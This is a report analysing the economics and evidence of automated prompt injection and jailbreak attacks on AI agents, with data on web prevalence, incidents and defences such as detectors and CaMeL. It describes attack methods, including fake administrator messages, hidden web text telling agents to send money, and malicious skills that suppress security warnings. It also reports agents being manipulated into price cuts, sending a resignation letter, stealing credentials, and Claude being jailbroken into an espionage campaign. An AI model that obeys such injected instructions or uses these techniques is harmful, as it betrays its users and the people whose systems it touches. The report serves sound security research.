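Most prompt injections and jailbreaks fail, so an attacker usually has to try many times, and each attempt made by hand takes time and attention. An attack runs at machine speed when software writes, tests and launches attempts without a person acting on each one, although a person may still choose the victim and the goal. The rate of machine-speed attacks varies widely. When Damianakis and Psounis used two graphics processors (GPUs) to attack Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 with different automated attackers, their own program, AutoPI, made about 100 attempts a minute and another made about two.

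### The argument and its cost model

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop in which the attacker proposes an input, tests it on the target, scores the result and revises the next proposal. Human red-teamers work this way too. Some automated attackers use a model with fixed weights to write the proposals and only give it notes on earlier failures. Others use reinforcement learning to change the weights, which takes more computation at the start but can make the model better at attacking in general.

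The argument that automation makes attacks cheaper has five premises.

1. An attempt costs little.
2. Each attempt has some chance of success.
3. Software can check whether an attempt succeeded.
4. Failed attempts provide information that improves later ones.
5. The attacker can reuse a successful attack, or the software that found it.

If they all hold, an attacker can buy successful attacks with computing time instead of skilled labour. The expected cost of one success is

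*F*/*S* + *c*/*p*,

where *F* is the fixed cost of building or training the attacker, *S* is the number of successes it goes on to produce, *c* is the cost of an attempt and *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. The second term is *c*/*p* because a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average.

Suppose an automated attacker costs $10,000 to build, and each attempt costs one cent and succeeds 0.05% of the time. A success then takes 2,000 attempts on average, which cost $20. The fixed cost adds $1,000 to each success if the attacker produces ten, but $1 if it produces 10,000. Learning from failures lowers the total cost per success by raising the success rate, and reuse lowers it by increasing the number of successes. Automatic checking keeps the cost of each attempt low because nobody has to read the results.

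Human attacks can also be cheap by this measure. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition with a $40,000 prize fund that produced 8,648 successful attacks, so each one cost less than $5 in prizes. But that figure excludes the time of the 464 participants, who made about 585 attempts each over three weeks. Most of them won little, and a criminal could not count on finding so many volunteers.

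### What an attempt costs

AutoPI took 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that Damianakis and Psounis ran on their own machines. Three other automated attackers took between 2.9 and 14.5 GPU-seconds per attempt, including a share of any training. At 100 attempts a minute, software could match the competition's total number of attempts in about 45 hours.

Each attempt also runs the target agent on its task, and the owner of a commercial model charges for that. The GPU figures for Haiku 5.5 exclude these fees. Damianakis and Psounis did not attack the strongest commercial models because hundreds of attempts per scenario with four attackers would have exceeded their budget. Some older methods needed far more queries. Nasr and colleagues cite one that sends the target 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens.

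An attacker that uses less compute per attempt may still use more per success. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), Yin, Jin and colleagues trained a small model with 4 billion weights to write injections. Damianakis and Psounis estimated that each of its attempts took at least 4.7 GPU-seconds, including training, almost eight times as much as AutoPI's. They then gave the two attackers 51 GPU-hours each on AgentDojo. The trained attacker succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios, and AutoPI's broadest search succeeded in 42.9%. The trained attacker therefore used just under four minutes of GPU time per successful scenario, and AutoPI used about seven and a half. In the cost model, the trained attacker's higher *p* more than made up for its higher *c*.

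The estimate for the trained attacker is a lower bound because Yin and colleagues trained it against commercial models and did not report what they paid. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that the training would have taken about 78 GPU-hours if the target models had run locally.

### Why a thousand attempts may achieve little

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of one automated attacker's direct prompt injections. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would give about a 39% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 would give more than 99%.

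This calculation can be badly wrong when scenarios differ as much as they did in CAISI's tests. Suppose one scenario in 20 has a 1% chance of success per attempt and the other 19 are impossible. The average is still 0.05%. After 1,000 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in the vulnerable one, but that is only 5% of the scenarios, and further attempts will not raise that share.

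Real results lie between these two cases. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts against GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same model family as Sol. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable, ten attempts would have succeeded at least once in about 87% of them, but the measured figure was 45.0%. AutoPI's results on AgentDojo differ even more from the formula's predictions. The table shows the share of scenarios with at least one success.

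| Attempts allowed per scenario | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| 133 | 24.4% | 5.2% |
| 529 | 42.9% | 6.2% |

From the rates in the first row, the formula predicts a rate above 99% for both models by 133 attempts. On Haiku 5.5, AutoPI went from succeeding in four of 97 scenarios to six, even though it kept changing its approach.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this pattern using data on mathematics problems and jailbreaks. The formula holds for any single prompt, so the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with *k*. The average over all prompts improves much more slowly, roughly as a power of *k*, because a few prompts have such a small chance of success on each attempt that they need very many attempts, and these make up a growing share of the prompts that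 have not yet succeeded.

Researchers can also use the spread of difficulty to forecast how often attacks will succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the chance of success per attempt varies between cases according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The share of cases that survive *k* attempts then falls in proportion to *k*<sup>−α</sup>, where a smaller α means that more cases have a chance close to zero. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the surviving cases unbroken. From 100 attempts per case, the method predicted jailbreak success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

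A ranking of attacks can therefore change with the number of attempts. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, an attack that randomly changes the text did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first try but better by the fifteenth. Their model uses a beta distribution, in which no case has a chance of success of exactly zero, so it predicts that the attack will eventually succeed in every case. That cannot be true when the agent is unable to do what the attacker wants.

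The effect of cheap attempts depends on the attacker's goal. Someone willing to rob any of a thousand companies needs only the most vulnerable one, and will probably find it by making many attempts. An attacker who wants one particular company's files might fail even after a million attempts.

### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a language model trained to attack other language models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained the model by self-play, in which it competes against several defenders that are also learning. In each round, GPT-Red receives a harmful goal and control over a small part of what a defender will read, such as one search result. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if that attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists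 and completes its original task. As the defenders improve, attacks that used to work stop earning rewards, and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of the competition's scenarios, which differed from those GPT-Red had trained on. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Part of this advantage came from being able to experiment. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without querying the target first, and much better when it could query it.

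The gap between 84% and 13% probably overstates the difference in skill between GPT-Red and the human competitors. Competitors could also see how an agent responded before they submitted an attack, but they divided their efforts among 13 models whose names they didn't know, and they could attack GPT-5.1 only in the second half. OpenAI calls both figures shares of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues call them average attack success rates, so 13% may not be the share of scenarios that the competitors broke as a group. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

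In another test, GPT-Red attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The company Andon Labs had installed the machine, and the agent took messages from customers, set prices and ordered stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a close simulation of it to practise on. GPT-Red then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It did this with a message written to look as if it came from an administrator. The harm was small and the target was a willing one, but the test showed that an attack developed in simulation could work on a system in use.

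OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to resist injections. One type of attack found by an early version of GPT-Red worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's direct injections as a whole succeeded 0.05% of the time in test environments held back from training. Indirect injections, which matter more for an agent that reads strangers' emails, succeeded more often. Wallace and colleagues put GPT-Red's success rate per attempt against GPT-5.6 at just under 4% in the competition's scenarios.

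Those rates show how well GPT-5.6 resists the attacker that helped to train it. Two months later, Yin and colleagues' much smaller attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 45.0% of AgentDyn scenarios against GPT-5.6 Terra and in 93.8% against GPT-5.6 Luna. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the models and scenarios differ, but they show that a model with a very low failure rate against one strong attacker may still fail often against another.

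Training GPT-Red took a very large amount of compute up front, about as much as the reinforcement learning behind one of OpenAI's recent commercial models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented training run for safety. OpenAI has kept the model internal, so outsiders can't reuse it. But Yin and colleagues have released an attacker that needed an estimated 78 GPU-hours, which suggests that an outsider could get useful results with far less compute.

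### People compared with software

Software overtook people at different times for different attacks. Simple algorithms have long been far better than people at finding adversarial examples for image classifiers, according to Nasr and colleagues. When researchers tried the same with language models, their methods were slow, expensive and hard to tune, and experts working by trial and error often did better. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still considered people the most effective attackers of language models.

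Earlier evidence had pointed the other way. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied 1,674 people who had tried to solve 30 hacking challenges involving language models. The authors work for Dreadnode, the security company that ran the challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Only about 5% of users automated anything. People working by hand were sometimes faster, especially on challenges that needed an unusual idea.

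This was not an experiment, and people who can write attack software may be better attackers anyway. The classification also favoured automation, because sessions with more than 1,000 requests were counted as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so the automated group was bound to include the most persistent users. The two papers may also disagree less than it seems, because Nasr and colleagues compared experts with general-purpose algorithms, while many of Mulla and colleagues' users were beginners.

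By July 2026, GPT-Red had achieved better results than even experienced human competitors, at least when someone else had chosen the scenario and the goal. A good automated attacker also keeps making progress on difficult tasks. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. Both did about equally well on the easier tasks, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 got stuck while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

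### Feedback outside the laboratory

Learning from failure helps when the attacker can see what happened. Wallace and colleagues gave the same model a fixed number of queries to a target. It succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each query than when it started over each time, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

A real attacker may get little feedback. If someone sends a hostile email to a company's assistant and nothing happens, the model may have ignored the instruction, a filter may have removed it, or the assistant may never have opened the email. The attacker would need to revise the attack differently in each case. An attacker who is stealing data will know the attack worked when the data arrives, but one who wants an assistant to hide a message from its owner might never find out.

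Developers get much better feedback than outsiders do when they attack their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker for its browser agent that receives the agent's full reasoning and actions after each simulated attempt. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders, and it considers its own access an advantage over them. One attack found this way made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes three automated attacks on Gemini, two of which use probability scores from the target to tell whether a revision has brought the attack closer to succeeding.

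Even perfect feedback can be useless if every attempt fails. Yin and colleagues tried two existing methods of training an attacker directly against GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. Neither attacker ever succeeded, so every attempt scored zero and training had nothing to reinforce. A sufficiently robust model can therefore block an attacker's attempts and also prevent it from learning. The protection is fragile, however, because the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained with a different method had some early successes and improved from there.

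Automatic scoring can also count an attack as successful when it isn't. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, one system had a rule against outputting special symbols. An attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the reply as a violation. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

Failed attempts can also get an attacker caught. Suppose that each live attempt has probability *p* of success and probability *d* of a detection that ends the attack, and otherwise has no effect. The chance of succeeding before detection is then

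*p*/(*p* + *d*).

With *p* at 0.05% and *d* at 1%, this is about 5%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that every failed attempt risks detection, but they didn't measure this risk. AutoPI could make hundreds of attempts without consequences and was given the user's request, the agent's visible replies and actions, and a verdict on each attempt. The researchers call these assumptions deliberately permissive and say that the results do not estimate the risk from real attackers.

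An attacker can reduce both problems by practising on a simulation or a similar model, running the loop there and sending the victim only the best attempt. If practice raises *p* for the live attempt to 20% and *d* stays at 1%, the chance of succeeding before detection is about 95%. GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine followed this pattern, though few attackers would have such an accurate simulation of their target.

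### Reuse and repetition

This kind of practice depends on attacks carrying over from one system to another. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker against GPT-5.6 Terra, then tested it on six models it had never attacked. Its success rate per scenario, over ten attempts, ranged from 21.8% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Against OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Luna it was 47.3%. Without the training, the same small model almost never succeeded.

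The attacker's general ability carried over here, since it wrote a new injection for each scenario. This kind of reuse can still work after the target is updated. After further training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the attacker succeeded in 82.3% of scenarios. It still succeeded in 73.9% against version 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injection.

Reusing an attacker doesn't always work well, though. When Damianakis and Psounis tested Yin and colleagues' released attacker against Haiku 5.5, it succeeded in five of 97 scenarios within 100 attempts. The benchmark's stock attack had succeeded in four on the first try. An attacker that works on only some companies' models spreads its fixed cost over fewer successes.

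Automated attackers also tend to repeat themselves, because training and search favour whatever has already worked. More than 99% of the trained attacker's successes against Qwen3.6-35B used the same technique. In early experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues often saw their attacker settle on a narrow class of strategies. Repetition makes later attempts less valuable, since an attempt that resembles 500 failures will probably fail too. A defender who learns to block one technique may also stop most of the attacker's attempts, but repetitive attacks are less useful for training a model to resist other techniques.

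When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine models at once, it produced more varied attacks and learned to look for each model's weaknesses. But these tailored attacks did not always work on the other eight models. An attacker may therefore have to choose between attacks that work on many models and attacks that exploit one model well.

People repeat themselves as well. In the public competition, one participant wrote the whole family of attacks that worked in 21 scenarios.

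### Why automation helps some attacks more than others

The loop works best when the attacker can tell quickly and reliably whether each attempt worked. The table compares the main kinds of attack on this basis. The times are rough estimates for an attacker who can practise on a suitable model.

| Attack | Time to test one attempt | Benefit from automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Well under a second | Very large, with software long ahead of people |
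| Jailbreak | Seconds | Large, though judging harmful answers is harder |
| Prompt injection | Seconds to minutes | Large if the attacker can practise |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Hours | Moderate |
| Poisoned pretraining data | Days to months | Small |

An attacker has to train a model on poisoned pretraining data to test it. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which comes to about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second would need about 14,000 hours to do them. One such test would take as much computing time as roughly 85 million AutoPI attempts.

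An attacker could practise on a smaller model. By the same rule, the smallest model in those experiments, with 600 million weights, would take about 30 GPU-hours to train. It might be a good guide for a simple backdoor, because the number of poisoned documents needed was about the same at every size. It would be a poor guide for a backdoor that makes an agent run harmful commands, since Hu and colleagues found that the success of this kind varied widely between models of different sizes. Tests of fine-tuning take much less compute, and Pallakonda and colleagues were able to do 161 runs on a model with 4 billion weights.

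The attacker also can't learn from practice whether the poisoned documents will get into the real training data and survive its filters. If a developer pretrains a new model twice a year, the attacker gets two real attempts a year and may wait months for each result. Software can write the poisoned documents for almost nothing, but it doesn't shorten the wait. The attack might still be worth it, because a single success could affect every user of the model.

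## Evidence of automated attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers built GPT-Red, AutoPI and similar programs to find weaknesses, not to profit from them. Evidence about real attackers comes from searches of the web, security companies' records of their customers' traffic, and investigations of particular break-ins. This evidence is patchy, because a company that loses data to an injected instruction may never notice the loss or may keep quiet about it.

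### Injections on the public web

In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which describes a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public web archive. Each monthly snapshot holds 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly from static sites such as blogs and forums, with little social media. Google searched for phrases common in known injections, used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and had people review what remained. Most of the first matches were false alarms, typically articles about prompt injection.

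Google sorted the real prompt injections into pranks, guidance for AI summaries, business promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and two malicious categories, data theft and destruction. It gave no counts. It found only a few attempts at data theft, none of them sophisticated, and thought most of the malicious examples were experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without counts, this could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google didn't say whether it had adjusted for that.

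In an independent study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, two catalogues of internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387. The table shows what the injections were for. Some had more than one purpose, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

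| Purpose | Injections | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Exposing bots | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

Nearly all the disruptive injections were requests for junk output, such as a list of random numbers, and only 157 contained destructive commands. Adding the 13 attempts at data theft gives about 170 injections, or 1.1% of the total, that could have done serious damage if the agent had enough access.

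Site operators placed 78% of the injections on their own sites, and the most common targets were programs that collect web pages in bulk. Many of these operators would probably call their injections a defence. They are still prompt injections, because a web page has no authority over the program reading it, but counting them all as attacks would be misleading.

The practice isn't new. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had copied a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time. A growth rate can't be calculated from this figure, because the sample leaves out pages whose owners had removed an injection before October 2025.

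Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, asking each model to summarise the affected page, which was supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. It was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text, without the formatting that shows which passages are hidden from human readers. The models produced errors in about a fifth of trials with a page's full source code, which was often too long for them, and these errors account for some of the apparent resistance. The models had no tools, so the results don't show how often a real agent would send money or delete files.

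A search for known phrases misses injections that are disguised or in other languages, and it can miss those that a site shows only to AI agents. The rate of one page in 124,000 is therefore a minimum. Skilled attackers are the most likely to avoid well-known phrases, so both surveys probably overrepresent amateurs.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a more hostile mix of attacker intents. Irrelevant output was still the most common, at 28.6% of the intents in Unit 42's records, but data destruction made up 14.2% and getting past AI content moderation 9.5%. Unit 42 gave no total, and its records come from its own detection systems rather than an even sample of the web, which may explain part of the difference.

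One site in those records contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to an account the attackers controlled. Another advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and hid text meant to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 described such injections as "actively weaponized" but knew of no confirmed case in which one had worked against an ad checker in use. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found more sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency.

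### A fivefold rise, and a 340% one

The most repeated figure of 2026 comes from the *AI Security Report 2026*, which Check Point Research, another security company, published in July. The report states that detections of "longer malicious payloads" rose roughly fivefold between March and May, when they approached 1% of observed prompts. The March figure was therefore about 0.2%.

Check Point Research counted long hostile prompts as a proxy for indirect injections, reasoning that instructions hidden in documents or meant for agents tend to be longer than what an attacker types into a chatbot. That is plausible, but the count would also include long jailbreaks pasted in by users. The company's summary gives neither the number of prompts nor the rate of false alarms, which matters a great deal when long hostile prompts are this rare. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200,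 false alarms would make up about half of the May figure. A change in the detector or a few new customers could also have produced much of the rise.

Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, the web page that promotes the report, omits this qualification in the heading "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months". In August, SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) repeated the figure as a count of indirect injections.

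No published measurement seems to support the often-repeated claim that prompt injection attacks have risen by 340%, so the claim is best ignored. Even a sound percentage, such as Google's 32%, would mean little without the starting count.

Check Point, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler all sell protection against the attacks they count, which gives them a reason to choose alarming categories and headlines. Their figures may still be accurate, and often nobody else has the data, but outsiders can't check the totals. Google's incentives are more mixed because it sells AI agents as well as security. Help Net Security reported Google's results, alongside similar ones from the security company Forcepoint, under the headline *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, although Google itself concluded that attackers were experimenting. Khodayari and colleagues deserve the most weight on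 prevalence because they published their definitions, method and counts, but they covered only web pages up to October 2025.

### Injection tools for sale

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools. The report is based on July research by the email security company Proofpoint, whose findings are more cautious than the headline.

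Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools advertised on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions, for example to send the victim's spreadsheets to the attacker. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental. It had not yet seen criminals use such hidden text regularly or on a large scale, and it doubted whether agents would process the instructions in one of the PDFs. It explains that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, quotes the Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron as saying that most reporting on the subject still came from research and speculation.

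By mid-2026 criminals were selling these tools, but there was little sign that buyers had succeeded with them. The tools also do less than the automated attackers in laboratories. They write hostile files, but Proofpoint describes none that tests them on a model and revises the ones that fail.

Clearly harmful attacks are easier to find among "skills", packages of instructions and code that people install to give an agent new abilities. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) analysed 157 confirmed malicious skills from public registries. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a later scan of about 150,000 skills, in which the researchers confirmed 400 as malicious, or one in 375. Data theft accounted for 89.8% of the malicious skills, compared with 0.1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web.

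The difference makes sense because a hostile web page depends on a visit from an agent that happens to have something worth stealing, while a skill is delivered directly to an agent that may already have its owner's files and passwords. Much of the harm is conventional, though. The most common technique among the 157 skills was to download and run a script. Another common technique was to change the agent's behaviour, for instance so that it did not pass on security warnings.

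### Automated campaigns against AI systems

In late February 2026 a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked public software projects, including some owned by Microsoft and Datadog. It looked for projects whose automated workflows would run a stranger's code with the project's own permissions (Sharma, 2026, *hackerbot-claw*). Such workflows are an ordinary configuration mistake, and exploiting them did not involve fooling a model.

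The bot also attacked AI coding assistants. At one project it replaced an AI code reviewer's standing instructions with text telling it to make an unauthorised change and approve the result. The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused and warned the maintainers. A subtler second attempt also failed. Even if the model had obeyed, only the false approval could have worked, because the project had not given the reviewer permission to change code. sysdesign-wiki's summary of Datadog's own account lists another failed injection attempt there.

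Accounts of the conventional attacks disagree about how many worked. Sharma says in one place that the bot ran its own code in "at least 4" of seven projects, and in another that it did so in at least six. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) gives five of seven. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, counts three of six as confirmed and two more as possible. Cohen's three is the safer figure, because Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells protection for these workflows and advertises it throughout Sharma's article.

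The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The bot stole a credential and used it 19 minutes later to change the project's code repository. The attacker also deleted 97 releases and published a malicious extension for a code editor. According to Cohen, the extension started five AI coding assistants on developers' machines and used them to collect credentials.

Nobody has established how much of this a person directed. The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. Cohen calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". It made six attempts against one project in 18 hours; the first four failed and the last two succeeded. It was evidently adjusting to its failures, as automated attackers do in the laboratory, but a person could easily have worked at that pace. Cohen counts 14 proposed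 code changes in about 37 hours of activity, a tiny fraction of AutoPI's rate.

In the attack on the coding tool Cline that same month, by contrast, the injection worked but there was no sign of an automated attacker. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) confirms AgentWiki's outline of the attack. The security researcher Adnan Khan published the flaw in Cline's bug-sorting agent on February 9. Eight days later an unknown attacker used it to release an altered version of Cline's software. In a statement in the AI Incident Database, Khan reports testing the flaw only on a copy of the project.

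Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) dates the release to 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17 and the corrected version to 11:23 a.m. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, without asking. Cline stresses that it delivered no malicious code, but OpenClaw gets full access to the computer it runs on, so an unwanted copy is still a risk. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a company blog, but the underlying figure is about 4,000 downloads. The number of developer machines may be lower, because one machine can download a package several times and automated build systems download packages too.

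Other attackers want the computers that models run on. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models left open to the internet and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. For *OllamaDrama* (2026), researchers set up a decoy model server and recorded what strangers sent it. Most prompts were trivial, such as sums, greetings or requests to reverse a word, probably to check that the model worked. A few requests used an old kind of web server attack against the software around the model, giving the location of a password file or private key in place of a model's name.

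### AI used against ordinary software

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes the best-known automated campaign, though it was not aimed at AI systems. A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

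The attackers first had to jailbreak Claude by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and splitting it into harmless-looking tasks. Claude's mistakes also slowed them down. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results.

Outside researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic released no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could have used to look for the same group or confirm the story. Some critics told the news site Ars Technica that the attackers had relied on familiar hacking tools and that the low number of successes was unimpressive. The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret. If it is a share of actions, a routine scan counts as much as choosing a victim, which people did. Anthropic sells AI for defending networks, so it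 had something to gain from the story, although admitting that spies had misused its product was also embarrassing.

Anthropic's announcement first described thousands of requests per second, but the company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower rate is faster than a person could type commands. The campaign is therefore reasonable evidence that software can carry out long stretches of an intrusion at machine speed, although the pace still depended on people at the main decisions.

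Later reports describe such methods as more widespread. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale application of generative models" by attackers. In October, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that criminals were selling an autonomous hacking tool and running it on stolen access keys for commercial models. Someone else then pays for every failed attempt, which reduces the attacker's costs below any laboratory estimate. The security company Bitsight, which found the tool, also measured a 67% increase in "AI agent chatter", a measure of discussion rather than attacks.

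A rise in attacks carried out with AI does not show that prompt injection or data poisoning has become more common. Counts of such break-ins do not measure how many injections were attempted or what share worked, and none of these campaigns is known to have involved poisoned training data. Google expects cheaper automation to increase injection attacks too, which is plausible but still a forecast. Hackerbot-claw is a rare case of an attacker that tried both conventional attacks and prompt injection in one campaign. Its conventional attacks succeeded against at least three projects, while its three known injections, all against Claude-based tools, failed. Three attempts are too few to say much about other models.

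## Defences against prompt injection under repeated attack

The AI code reviewer that hackerbot-claw attacked refused the hostile instructions, and it also lacked permission to change code. Most defences against prompt injection work in one of these two ways. Prompts, detectors and training make the model less likely to follow injected text, while system designs limit what can happen if it does.

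The difference between stopping most attacks and stopping all of them matters most when an attacker can keep trying. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

### Prompts, detectors and training

The simplest defence is to change the prompt. Spotlighting marks where each piece of text came from and tells the model how to treat it, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Both slightly reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the model completed, from 61.9% without a defence to 57.7% with spotlighting and 60.8% with sandwiching. They also gave modest protection. Across five fixed attacks, the average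 attack success rate fell from 33.3% to 29.1% with spotlighting and to 17.1% with sandwiching.

A detector is a separate classifier that checks each document before the agent reads it and blocks anything that looks like an injection. It works with any model, but false alarms are a problem because real injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one web page in 124,000. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless page in 1,000 would raise about 124 false alarms for every page that contained a real injection.

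Researchers disagree about how much detectors reduce an agent's usefulness. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the detectors PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of ordinary tasks an agent completed by a quarter to a half. A study by He and colleagues found no such loss with PIGuard on Qwen3-4B. When an attack was present, however, the agent completed the user's task in 33.8% of cases with PIGuard and 44.5% without it, probably because the detector discarded the whole document, including the parts the agent needed. The two teams used different models, and the loss may also depend on how a developer installs the detector.

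Some detectors examine the agent's behaviour instead of the document's wording. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the document probably prompted them. In tests by He and colleagues, MELON raised the average time per task from 3.5 to 12.2 seconds in the simulated Slack and from 7.7 to 21.2 seconds in the travel service.

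Developers can also train the model itself on documents that contain injections, rewarding it for finishing the user's task and ignoring the injected instructions. This is harder than training against jailbreaks, where the model can refuse, because an agent has to disregard one sentence in an email and still use the others. If it learns to stop whenever a document looks suspicious, it will be safe but not very useful. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on successful attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama 3.1 8B completed from 40.2% to 15.5%.

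### One email request through CaMeL

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. A privileged model has the tools and never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a quarantined model without tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), published in 2025, builds on this design. Its capabilities are tags that record where a piece of data came from and who may read it.

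Willison explains the system with an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The system handles this request as follows.

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
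2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags the contents as untrusted.
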